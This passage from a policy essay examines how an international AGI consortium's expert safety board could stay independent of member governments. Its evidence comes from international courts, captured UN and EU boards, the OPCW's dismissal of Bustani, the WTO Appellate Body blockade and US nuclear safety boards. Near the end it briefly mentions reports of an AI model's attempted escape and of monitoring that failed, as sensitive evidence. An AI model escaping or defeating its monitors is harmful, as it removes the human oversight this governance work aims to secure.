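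A strict conflict-of-interest rule may leave very few candidates. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are realistic. Suppose 500 people in the world could judge a safety case for the largest training runs, and 350 of them work for AI companies or for the firms that supply their chips and data centres. Of the other 150, perhaps 50 still own shares from an earlier job and another 50 depend on a company for grants or computing time. If half of the remaining 50 refuse to give up their research or go through security vetting, 25 are left for perhaps nine seats. The safety directorate would also be trying to hire from those 25.

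Field's survey can't measure the shortage of independent experts, but it suggests that too few people outside the companies know AI safety concepts. Academics made up about two-thirds of the sample, so people outside the companies are not hard to find, but only three in ten of those academics knew more about instrumental convergence than its name.

The consortium could loosen its rules to accept former company staff who have sold their shares, or who left at least two years earlier. Selling shares removes the financial conflict of interest, but stock in a private company can be hard to sell. A two-year gap reduces loyalty to old colleagues, but it might also mean that a new member's practical experience was with models several generations old.

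Members could also stay on the board and withdraw from decisions that affect a company they have ties to. That works for a body that regulates many firms, but if one company had the contract to build the consortium's models, a member with ties to it would have to withdraw from almost every important vote. Someone with shares in a rival would also have a conflict, because refusing to approve a training run might help the rival catch up. Conflict checks would therefore need to cover interests in stopping a run as well as in approving it.

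An ethics office could examine each candidate's finances for conflicts of interest, publish a summary before the states voted, and repeat the check every year. The governments that nominated the candidates should not do this themselves, since they would have a strong incentive to overlook problems. The office would find shares and consulting contracts fairly easily, but it would be much less likely to find out that a member hoped to work for an AI company after leaving the board. The rules might therefore also need to bar members from such jobs for a few years and pay them enough to make up for it.

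Over several years, the consortium could enlarge the pool of experts by funding safety research at universities and providing enough computing time that researchers would not have to ask companies for it. These researchers would be independent of the companies, but they would depend on funding from the project whose training runs they might one day have to stop.

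## Whether independent members follow the governments that appoint them

A treaty can forbid independent members from taking instructions, as the European Coal and Steel Community's did, but the ban alone does not show how they will vote. International courts provide the best evidence, because their judges also sit as individuals and some courts publish each judge's vote.

### Judges at The Hague

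The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states. It has 15 permanent judges, no two from the same country, and all of them must be impartial. Judges may still hear a case that involves their own country. If a country in a case has no judge of its nationality on the court, it can appoint an ad hoc judge for that case. Lord Phillimore, who helped design this rule in 1920, thought that a judge from each side would protect both parties' interests and help the court understand their legal systems.

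Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, used regression analysis of cases from 1946 to 2004 to test whether judges' votes followed factors that should not matter in law, such as the judge's nationality. Judges voted for their home state, or the state that had appointed them, about 90% of the time. When neither side was their own, they tended to favour the state whose wealth was closer to that of their own country. NATO membership and the Cold War made no significant difference.

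Ma and Guo (2017) repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2016 in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*. The judges voted on the substance in 18 of the 32 cases the court decided in that period. Of the 35 judges with a link to one of the parties, 31 (89%) sided with that party. The other judges cast 51% of their votes for applicants and 49% for respondents.

All four judges who voted against the state that had appointed them did so in unanimous decisions. For example, Gilbert Guillaume, whom France had appointed, joined every other judge in finding that France had broken an agreement with Djibouti. In the other 14 cases, all 27 judges with a link to a party sided with it. If experts on a safety board behaved like this, a government's nominee might join a unanimous refusal but would almost never cast the deciding vote against a training run the government wanted.

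The later study did not confirm everything in the earlier one. Once Ma and Guo took nationality into account, they found no significant effect of how similar the judge's country was to each party in democracy or wealth. They measured similarity by taking the gap between the judge's country and the respondent and subtracting the gap between the judge's country and the applicant. For example, on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, a judge's country scoring 9 is 12 points from a respondent at −3 and two points from an applicant at 7. The difference of 10 means that the judge's country is much closer to the applicant. The study could easily have missed a modest bias, because up to 17 judges heard the same arguments in each case, so its 270 votes in 18 cases contain less information than 270 independent votes would.

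They also report strong evidence that judges favour countries with the same majority language as their own, but their figures are less clear. Judges sided with a respondent that shared their language in 11 of 14 votes, but with an applicant that shared it in only seven of 16. After they controlled for nationality, the effect for respondents fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect for applicants disappeared.

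The preference for one's own side is much better established, but the votes do not show what causes it. Thirty-three of the 35 judges were ad hoc appointments. A government chooses an ad hoc judge after the dispute has begun and can read what the candidates have written about the legal question, so the judge may honestly agree with the government. Il Ro Suh's earlier count, covering 1922 to 1967, found that about 91% of ad hoc judges sided with their governments, compared with about 70% of permanent judges. This fits the idea that choosing a judge for one case matters more than nationality, although both permanent judges in the later study also voted for their home states.

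A member's reasons for voting as their government wants may not matter to a consortium, because the training run goes ahead either way. But national bias would do more damage on its safety board than at the International Court of Justice. The court usually has one judge from each side, so their biases cancel out. A safety board has no opposing party, so if all the governments paying for a model want to train it, their nominees will all lean the same way.

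The table shows the size of the effect on a five-member board that needs four votes to proceed. As before, each member independently has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run, but now every member's government wants the run. The other two rates come from the court, so the table is only an illustration.

| How often each member sides with the government | Chance that the board stops a dangerous run |
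|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 81% |
| 70% (permanent judges, 1922–1967) | 47% |
| 88% (ad hoc judges, 2005–2016) | 11% |

If only two of the five members lean towards their governments, at the 88% rate, and the other three are unbiased, the board stops the run 59% of the time. The board's decision therefore depends heavily on whether experts are more like ad hoc judges or like judges who serve full time for years.

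### Judges in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights mostly hears complaints by individuals against governments. Each member state has one judge. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elects the judge from three candidates the state's government nominates. When a panel of seven or more judges decides a case, it normally includes the judge from the accused country.

The political scientist Erik Voeten analysed the court's dissents in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) and found much less national bias. Judges did not systematically favour countries culturally similar or politically allied to their own. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was accused. Judges from formerly socialist countries were, if anything, harder on their own governments.

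Differences between the courts could explain this. A Strasbourg judge serves for years and hears cases against many governments, whereas an ad hoc judge at The Hague is appointed for one dispute. A government that loses at The Hague may lose territory or fishing grounds, while one that loses at Strasbourg usually pays some compensation and perhaps changes a law. The two studies also measured different things. Posner and de Figueiredo's 90% includes every vote for the judge's own side, even those an unbiased judge would have cast. Voeten compared judges' decisions in divided cases, which makes it easier to distinguish loyalty to one government from a general tendency to side with governments.

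Voeten, in *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, found that the main disagreement among judges on the European Court of Human Rights was between activists, who wanted the court to hold governments to more demanding standards, and judges who preferred restraint. The judges' legal traditions and their countries' human rights records did not explain which side a judge took. Appointment politics explained more, because governments that were keener on European integration tended to send more activist judges.

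A government could use the same method on a safety board by nominating an expert who already thinks that most safety cases are too strict. The expert would be legally independent but would usually vote as the government hoped without being told to. A ban on instructions would not prevent this, so the rules for choosing members would have to deal with it.

Career insecurity is easier to fix. Until 2010, Strasbourg judges served six-year terms and needed their governments to renominate them for another. A reform then gave them a single nine-year term. Because the reform took effect immediately, *Fixed-Term vs Renewable Terms* could compare how judges voted in cases involving their own countries before and after they lost the chance of another term.

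After the reform, judges also wrote more separate opinions alongside the court's judgments. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. They are weaker evidence than votes, because a judge can criticise a government in writing after the court has already decided against it. Even so, the change is in the direction we would expect if the old system had made judges more careful about offending their governments.

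### Boards that governments took back

A government that dislikes how independent members behave can also change the rules to make them its representatives, as happened at UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Food Safety Authority.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, began with an Executive Board of 18 people. Its 1945 constitution required them to act on behalf of the whole General Conference, in which all member states sit, and not as representatives of their governments. The conference was supposed to choose people with experience in the arts, sciences and education. In 1954 it amended the constitution to make board members representatives of their governments. The main argument was that the board prepared the programme and budget, and governments that had to pay wanted members who could say what their governments would accept. The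 members were still named individuals until 1991, when the conference gave the seats to the states themselves.

The WHO's constitution has similar origins, but it was less clear about the status of board members. It asked selected member states each to designate a person "technically qualified in the field of health". The board had to act on behalf of the whole Health Assembly, and for decades the usual understanding was that its members served as individuals. But many were senior officials in health ministries, who were unlikely to oppose their own ministers. In 1998 the assembly decided that states should designate board members as government representatives. It presented this as a clarification of the existing text, which avoided a constitutional amendment that two-thirds of member states would have had to ratify. A consortium that wants to protect its experts should therefore state their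 independence explicitly in the treaty, because governments can reinterpret vague wording much more easily than they can amend a clear rule.

The EU created the European Food Safety Authority, which advises it on food risks, in response to the food scandals of the 1990s, including mad cow disease. Under the 2002 founding law, the management board had 14 members and a representative of the European Commission. The EU's member states jointly chose the 14 for their competence from a longer list drawn up by the Commission, and no country had a right to a seat. A 2019 law gave every member state its own seat, and the new board took over in July 2022. The Commission and the European Parliament have two seats each, and four go to consumer, environmental, farming and industry groups.

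According to the 2019 law, lawmakers changed the board's membership mainly to follow the model the EU had adopted for its other agencies and to involve national governments more. They added that the board dealt with administration and finance, so changing its members would not affect the independence of the scientific work. Panels of independent experts still write the authority's opinions on whether a pesticide or additive is safe. But the board appoints those experts on the executive director's proposal, so governments now have a larger role in choosing them.

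All three boards controlled budgets or programmes, which matter to governments. The food authority is the most useful precedent because its reformers separated control of the organisation from scientific judgement. But its panels only advise. The Commission and national governments make the final decisions about what may be sold, so lawmakers could leave the panels independent without giving up much power. Panels that could ban a pesticide by themselves might not have kept their independence so easily.

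### A council that stayed independent

The Governing Council of the European Central Bank has kept its independent members since 1998, although it has far more power than those boards. It consists of the bank's six executive directors and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. The EU treaties forbid members to take instructions from any government and forbid governments to try to influence them. The governors have equal votes on interest rates, whatever the size of their countries, though they have taken turns voting since 2015.

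Governments can change the European Central Bank's treaty only if they all agree, which probably helps its governors stay independent. The bank also earns its own income, so it does not have to ask governments for money every year. Independence was also part of the bargain that created the bank. Germany was reluctant to give up its currency without assurance that other governments could not push the new bank into tolerating inflation. Each government accepted that it could not instruct its own governor because it wanted the other governors to be free from instructions.

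AGI consortium members might make a similar bargain. The Netherlands may accept having an independent expert if that also keeps the American expert from simply approving what Washington wants. But members would have to fear other governments more than they want to go faster. Governments that all want the next model soon have much less need for a neutral council than governments that disagree about inflation do.

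The bank also separates decisions that need expert judgement from decisions about ownership. When the council decides on matters such as the bank's capital or the distribution of its profits, votes are weighted by each country's share of the capital, and the six executive directors have no vote. A consortium could do almost the same by giving each expert one vote on a safety case and weighting governments' votes on the budget.

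### Published or secret votes

In 2017, Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued that international courts face a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can have high levels of any two of independence, accountability and transparency, but not all three. Independence means that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means that someone can check the judges, mainly by deciding whether to reappoint them. Transparency means that outsiders can find out how each judge voted.

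A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how the judge voted and has some power over the judge's future. A court can protect its judges by keeping their votes secret, so that governments don't know how they voted, or by making their terms non-renewable, so that governments can't deny them reappointment.

| Design | Court that uses it | What it would mean for a safety board |
|---|---|---|
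| Published votes, renewable terms | International Court of Justice | A government can refuse to renominate an expert who voted against a run |
| Published votes, single terms | European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | The government knows how the expert voted but cannot withhold another term |
| Secret votes, renewable terms | Court of Justice of the European Union | The government controls reappointment but does not officially know how the expert voted |

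Secret votes would suit a classified project, but they would protect experts less than they seem to. If a five-member board needs four votes to proceed and refuses, at least two members must have objected. A government with no other information would put the chance that its nominee was one of them at 40% or more. It would probably also have the expert's past writings or office gossip to go on, and some governments have intelligence services that could find out how members voted. Since nothing stops members from telling their governments how they voted, a government could come to treat silence as disloyalty.

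A government can hold an unsigned decision against an individual member. At the World Trade Organization's appeals body, three of the seven members heard each appeal, and the published report did not attribute opinions to individuals. In 2016 the United States nevertheless blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, citing rulings by panels on which he had sat.

The European Central Bank's council publishes summaries of its monetary policy discussions without naming members, partly so that governors do not come under pressure to vote for their own country's interests. This does not always keep members' positions secret. When the council approved an emergency bond-buying plan in 2012, the bank's president said that one member had disagreed. That member was widely known to be the head of the German central bank, who had criticised the idea in public.

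Secret voting would also hide members who follow their governments. Researchers needed the court's published votes to find that judges at The Hague side with their own governments about 90% of the time. If a safety board kept its votes secret, the other governments and the public might never find out that one member had approved every run a particular government wanted. They would have to trust the board's judgment of classified evidence without even a voting record to check.

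The stronger design for a safety board is therefore to publish votes and give members single, fairly long terms. Dunoff and Pollack would also generally put independence first and pair it with transparency. The drawback is that governments could not remove an expert for poor performance until the term ended, although rules on removal for cause would still cover misconduct. This is a real problem on a board that can stop a project worth billions, and staggered terms only limit it.

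Single terms also leave a government some influence, since an expert who cannot be reappointed still needs another job. A member in the last year of a term who hopes to run a national AI institute has a reason to avoid votes that would displease the government. The board could publish its reasons at once and how each member voted several years later. The delay would have to outlast any ban on former members working for governments or AI companies, or the votes would become public just as those members were looking for work.

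Some scholars think the trilemma gives too much weight to formal rules. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* summarises one such reply, which draws on Latin American courts. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to protect judges could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure them. Courts in Costa Rica and Argentina achieved some independence despite strong accountability. A consortium of countries with strong courts and a free press would therefore have an advantage in protecting board members' independence that no term length could provide.

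### From judges to AI experts

Judges are an imperfect guide to how AI experts would vote, and experts could be more or less biased than judges. Judges apply existing law, and other lawyers can read and criticise their reasons. AI experts would be forecasting what a new system might do, from evidence that most of their colleagues could not see. When evidence is unclear, an expert can give a government the benefit of the doubt without feeling dishonest, so bias could be worse than in a court.

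Governments would also have a stake in the votes of a consortium's safety board more often than in judges' votes. In Ma and Guo's data, only 35 of 270 votes came from judges with a link to one of the parties, whereas every board vote on a large training run would matter to every member's government.

On the other hand, governments have less control over an AI expert's career than over a diplomat's or a legal adviser's. A computer scientist can return to a university or join a company, and may care more about what other researchers think than what a foreign ministry thinks. Experts also have strong views on AI risk, which may predict their votes better than nationality does, as judicial philosophy did for judges in Strasbourg. Governments would then influence votes mainly by choosing whom to nominate.

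The health and food boards provide weaker evidence about how individual members vote. The WHO's board has usually worked by consensus, so there are no voting records from before and after 1998 to show whether members behaved differently once they officially represented their governments. Many were ministry officials both before and after the change, and may have behaved much the same.

A full-time board whose members serve single terms would be more like the European Court of Human Rights, while a part-time board whose members governments can pick with a particular decision in mind would be more like the International Court of Justice. If a consortium let governments send a substitute expert to an important checkpoint vote, that expert would be very much like an ad hoc judge.

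## Removal, vacant seats and budgets as means of pressure

A government that cannot win an expert's vote may be able to dismiss the expert, leave the seat empty when the term ends, withhold documents or threaten to cut the budget. The United States would probably be the largest funder of an AGI consortium, so its record with expert bodies matters most.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director general in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. The convention that set up the organisation forbade him to take instructions from any government and had no procedure for dismissing him.

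In February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign, citing his management of the organisation. The American complaints included poor financial control, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

He refused to go, so the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five against, and 18 abstained. It failed because it needed two-thirds of all the Council's members, or 28 votes. The United States then secured a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

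The two bodies counted abstentions differently. The full conference required two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and the motion got 87% of those. It would have failed under the Council's rule, because only 49% of the states that voted or abstained supported it. The Council's motion got 17 of the 22 votes cast for or against, so it would have passed under the conference's rule. A consortium that wants its experts to be hard to remove should therefore require two-thirds of all members, so that abstaining has the same effect as voting against removal.

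Bustani challenged his dismissal before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no employment tribunal could review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that member states could pressure officials if they were free to end a term at will. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had.

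Bustani also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges did not need to decide whether this was true. He had not asked for his job back, so they awarded him his salary to May 2005 and €50,000 for the moral injury, a twentieth of what he had claimed.

The dismissal therefore succeeded in practice. It cost the organisation about three years of the official's pay, and the ruling came almost 15 months after he left. If governments dismissed a safety board member in the same way just before a checkpoint vote, the training run could end long before a court ruled.

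States can have good reasons for wanting a director general they trust. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out that the head of an international organisation has a dual position and is more than an employee. The OPCW argued that the loss of confidence in its director general itself endangered its work. That argument is much weaker for an expert who only judges safety cases, because the expert does not run the organisation or negotiate with its members.

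### Robert Watson's second term

Governments can replace an expert without dismissing them by backing another candidate when the expert's term ends. Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist, had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since 1997. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. When Watson stood for a second term in April 2002, the American government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won by 76 votes to 49.

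The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil caused the change. Many states wanted a chair from a developing country, and the IPCC's members broke no rule by electing one. The panel did not become less outspoken either, and in its 2007 report it called the warming of the climate unequivocal. Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports, so replacing the chair changes them very little, but replacing one member of a five-person safety board could change the result of a vote.

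### An appeals court with no judges

The United States emptied the World Trade Organization's appeals court, the Appellate Body, without dismissing anyone. Its members served four-year terms, renewable once, but every appointment needed consensus among the WTO's member states, so any one of them could block it. The United States blocked Seung Wha Chang's reappointment in 2016 and began blocking all new appointments in 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, and hearing an appeal required three.

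American officials of both parties had complained for years that the Appellate Body was reading obligations into trade agreements that governments had never accepted. President Biden inherited the block on appointments and did not reverse it, as Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. On 21 April 2026 the United States stopped a proposal by 130 countries to fill the seven seats, for the 96th time by Kanth's count in *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (2026). The United States repeated that day that nobody had dealt with its fundamental concerns (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

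WTO panels still hear trade disputes, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which leaves the case unresolved. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that this has happened to most panel rulings. The United States made such an appeal in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The European Union, China, Canada and others agreed in 2020 to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but their agreement does not bind the United States.

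At the WTO, an empty bench helps whichever government lost the case. On a safety board, the effect of empty seats would depend on whether training runs go ahead by default. If a run needs four votes out of five to proceed, a board with only three members can't approve it, so a government that wants the run to start soon has a strong reason to fill the seats. If a run proceeds unless three members vote to stop it, a board with two members has too few votes to do so, and the same government has a reason to leave the seats empty.

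The cautious default also rewards a government that wants the project to fail. A state whose companies were ahead of the consortium could refuse every candidate and halt the work without arguing that it was dangerous. The other members would then have a fair complaint and would want to bypass the board.

### A nuclear safety board with one member

Hastings-Woodhouse modelled much of her expert board on the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons sites, must respond publicly to the safety board's recommendations but need not follow them. The safety board's staff depend on the department for most of their information.

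In May 2018 the US Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which restricted what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could learn. Contractors had to go through the department before giving the board information, and officials could withhold draft documents. The order also treated the board's job as protecting the public outside the nuclear sites, not the workers inside them. Congress responded in December 2019 with a defence law that strengthened the board's right of access. The Energy Secretary must now give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The board and the department also signed a memorandum on access in 2022.

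This seemed to be enough for a while. In July 2025, acting chairman Summers (2025) reported to Congress that there had been no denials in the previous six months. In the next report, DNFSB (2026) again listed no formal denials but complained of delays. According to Lee (2026), the department had supplied only one of the five items discussed in that report by April 2026.

The department then denied eight requests outright in the first half of 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), and some of these refusals ended access the board's staff had long had. As a result, the board could not evaluate the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas. The department was also withholding many draft safety rules. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) describes the board's complaints to Congress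 about access to unredacted reports from top officials and schedules of highly hazardous work.

The board was also running out of members. It should have five and needs three for a quorum, which it lost when Joyce Connery retired in early 2025. Thomas Summers' term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, described the board as still working at limited capacity. Lee was still the only member in July 2026. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the page for a briefing held in November, criticises the White House for not nominating enough members.

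The Spokesman-Review, citing government auditors, reported that without a quorum for a year, the board could give the department little more than informal advice. It could no longer send the formal recommendations that the department has to answer in public. In July 2026 the board also stopped publishing many of its routine reports on the sites, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

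The evidence for a plan to destroy the board is mixed. The White House supported raising its budget by about 7%, to $45 million. In Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*, Summers said that the administration strongly supported the board's mission. DNFSB OIG (2025), a report by the board's inspector general, notes that the board has not had all five members since before the pandemic, so earlier presidents and Senates share the blame for the vacancies.

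The board has also damaged itself. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that earlier assessments had traced much of its decline to bad relations among its members. One chairman, Sean Sullivan, resigned in 2018 after recommending that the government abolish the board. But a seat stays empty whether a president neglects to fill it or leaves it vacant on purpose, and critics will find neglect much harder to prove.

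### What an American president can now do

President Trump has also dismissed experts directly. In June 2025 he fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission licenses civilian reactors, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites its risk limits as a model. The Senate had confirmed Hanson by 81 votes to 17 for a term ending in June 2029, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *NRC Chair Confirmed by Senate*. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

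Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation, describes Hanson's firing as the first of a commissioner and says he had spoken out about the agency's independence. More than 400 staff have left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since Trump returned to office. At a meeting about reactor licensing that summer, Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

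Also in June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. He accused them of conflicts of interest, and gave as another reason that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. That delay came from the members' staggered terms, which are supposed to stop any one government from replacing everyone at once. Two days after the dismissals, he named eight replacements. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

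Committees that only advise have little legal protection against such pressure. Cary reports in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that in August 2026 the Energy Department ended local groups' right to choose their own representatives on the board that advises it on cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site. The White House was expected to pick the 20 members from 25 applicants.

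Agencies with legal powers seemed safer until 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. He alleged no misconduct and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The justices held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not limit his power to remove her. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent.

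The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The justices did not define executive power and left open whether a body that exercises none of it can still have protected members. An expert board with a veto therefore has a weaker claim to protection than one that only advises. If Congress created the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, with power to stop a government project, the president could very probably fire any member who voted to stop it.

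The central bank is the exception. On the same day, the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), they upheld the rule that a president needs cause to remove a governor, and required him to give her notice and a hearing first. They relied on the history of the national banks that Congress founded from 1791 onwards, and a board for AGI has no comparable history.

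Congress could still protect a safety board by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose a training run needs votes from four of five Senate-confirmed members. If a president fires two sceptics, the remaining three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, shows how long that can take. Trump fired one of its members in January 2025, and National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports that the board could not issue final decisions until new members took office a year later. Its staff kept investigating cases in the meantime. If engineers at an AGI project also kept working during such a gap, the board would have lost its power.

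A consortium's experts would be international officials under a treaty, so the Bustani ruling would be a closer precedent than *Slaughter*. But *Slaughter* could still affect the negotiations, because a president who insists on controlling every American official who exercises executive power might object to letting foreign experts halt work at a data centre in Texas.

### New names for the AI safety institutes

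Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes inside government departments in late 2023, without passing laws to protect them. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

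The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluate national security risks. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what the department called burdensome regulation by other governments.

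Neither institute stopped doing technical work. The British one announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, and the American one published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. Its staff may have judged the models fairly, but a safety directorate whose mandate included promoting one member's industry would have trouble persuading the other members that its evaluations were fair. The governments needed only an announcement to make these changes, so a consortium should write its directorate's tasks into the treaty.

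### What each remedy would have blocked

Founders of a consortium could try to protect its experts by allowing removal only for cause, appointing experts for single long terms, extending each term automatically until a successor takes over, or committing funding years in advance. None of these measures would have helped in every case.

| Remedy | Would probably have blocked | Would not have blocked |
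|---|---|---|
| Removal for cause, with the expert in office until an independent body rules | Dismissal of Bustani, Hanson and the vaccine committee | Watson's defeat, the WTO vacancies, the loss of access to nuclear sites |
| Single long terms | Threats to withhold reappointment | Outright dismissal, vacancies |
| Automatic extension | Most of the WTO vacancies | Dismissal, retirement |
| Multi-year or escrowed budget | Threats to withhold contributions | Dismissal, vacancies, loss of access |

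A rule that experts can be removed only for cause gives them little protection unless someone outside the government can enforce it quickly. Hanson had this protection by law and was removed anyway. Bustani won his case but did not get his job back. Cook kept hers because the courts let her stay while her case went on. A treaty could name a small tribunal in advance and let an accused expert keep voting until it ruled. An expert guilty of real misconduct could then vote on a training run before the ruling, so the tribunal should have to decide within weeks.

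With a single non-renewable term, Watson would still have left in 2002, but he would have had no second term to lose while he served. Longer terms also slow the effect of a block on appointments. If the Appellate Body's seven members had served single nine-year terms, staggered evenly, a seat would have fallen vacant about every 15 months. A complete block would then have taken five to six and a half years to leave fewer than three members, compared with about two and a half in reality. That is longer than one presidential term, but the American block has already continued into a third.

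Automatically extending members' terms would have dealt with the block on WTO Appellate Body appointments more directly, since members would have stayed until the states agreed on successors. The United States would probably have fought this, because it already objected to the rule that let members finish cases they had begun before their terms ended.

Letting members stay past their terms would have helped the nuclear safety board less, because it lost its quorum when a member retired. The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access also barred most members from staying on. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains that Summers could have stayed to preserve a quorum, but the board had already lost its quorum and would still have been one member short with him.

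A member who stays on after their term ends is also easier to pressure. If a government can seat a successor whenever it likes, the member knows that an unwelcome vote may get them replaced. Letting the scientific academies fill any seat on which the states cannot agree would avoid this. It would also stop a government from keeping a seat empty by rejecting every candidate, which is how one government emptied the Appellate Body.

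Money played a small part in these cases. The nuclear safety board was losing its members while the White House supported a larger budget for it, so a guaranteed budget would not have helped. Only Bustani's case involved an alleged threat to withhold funds. That threat would have been much weaker if the OPCW had already held two or three years of American contributions in escrow, in an account that the United States could not draw on.

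Escrow would be practical for a safety directorate, though probably not for the whole consortium. If the directorate cost €100 million a year, five years of funding would be €500 million, less than 2% of what the Brussels laboratory would spend in its first three years. The founders could pay this into escrow before the first training run. It would give the directorate some of the security that the High Authority had from its levy, without a tax on an industry. The account would have to be outside the host country, which could otherwise freeze it.

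None of the four remedies would have got the nuclear safety board its documents. The board had a legal right to them, but the department could refuse because its work did not need the board's consent. If the engineers needed an expert board's approval, the board could treat a missing test report as a failed safety case and wait. Withholding evidence would then delay the run, unless a government could also revoke the security clearance an expert needed to read it.

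## Security clearances and inspector designation as means of pressure

A government that controls access to a project's secrets can limit an expert's influence on the board without dismissing them. If it revokes the expert's security clearance, the expert may keep the title, salary and vote but can no longer read the classified evidence. States that accept international weapons inspectors have a similar power, because they can usually refuse individual inspectors.

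### Why an AGI project would be secret

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a model that may have cost billions to train, without the safeguards around it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights unless a government helps them.

Training methods are worth stealing too. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model. If it leaked, other developers could use it to make the largest existing models much more capable. The consortium they propose would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from its own member states. It would also run background checks on staff, monitor their private lives, and bar them from similar work after they left.

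Safety evidence can be just as sensitive. A report that a model can help design a pathogen may have to explain how it could do so, and a report on a model's attempted escape reveals which monitoring failed. So security officials will want to restrict access to some of the documents that a safety board most needs.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may make the project less secure, so they propose that many states join the ban on outside training runs but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A state excluded from that research could have an expert on the board who is not allowed to see what the board is voting on.

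### What a clearance opens

In the United States, the executive branch grants clearances. An agency sponsors the candidate, investigators look into matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal record, and trained officials decide whether access would be "clearly consistent" with national security. The same agencies can later withdraw the clearance.

A clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets. The officials who hold a document must also accept that the person needs it, so a government can deny an expert a particular test report without revoking their clearance.

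Foreigners cannot normally hold an American security clearance, but American agencies can choose to give a foreign specialist limited access to a particular programme. If a nine-member safety board had at most two Americans, at least seven of its members would depend for access on those agencies' decisions or on a special agreement between governments.

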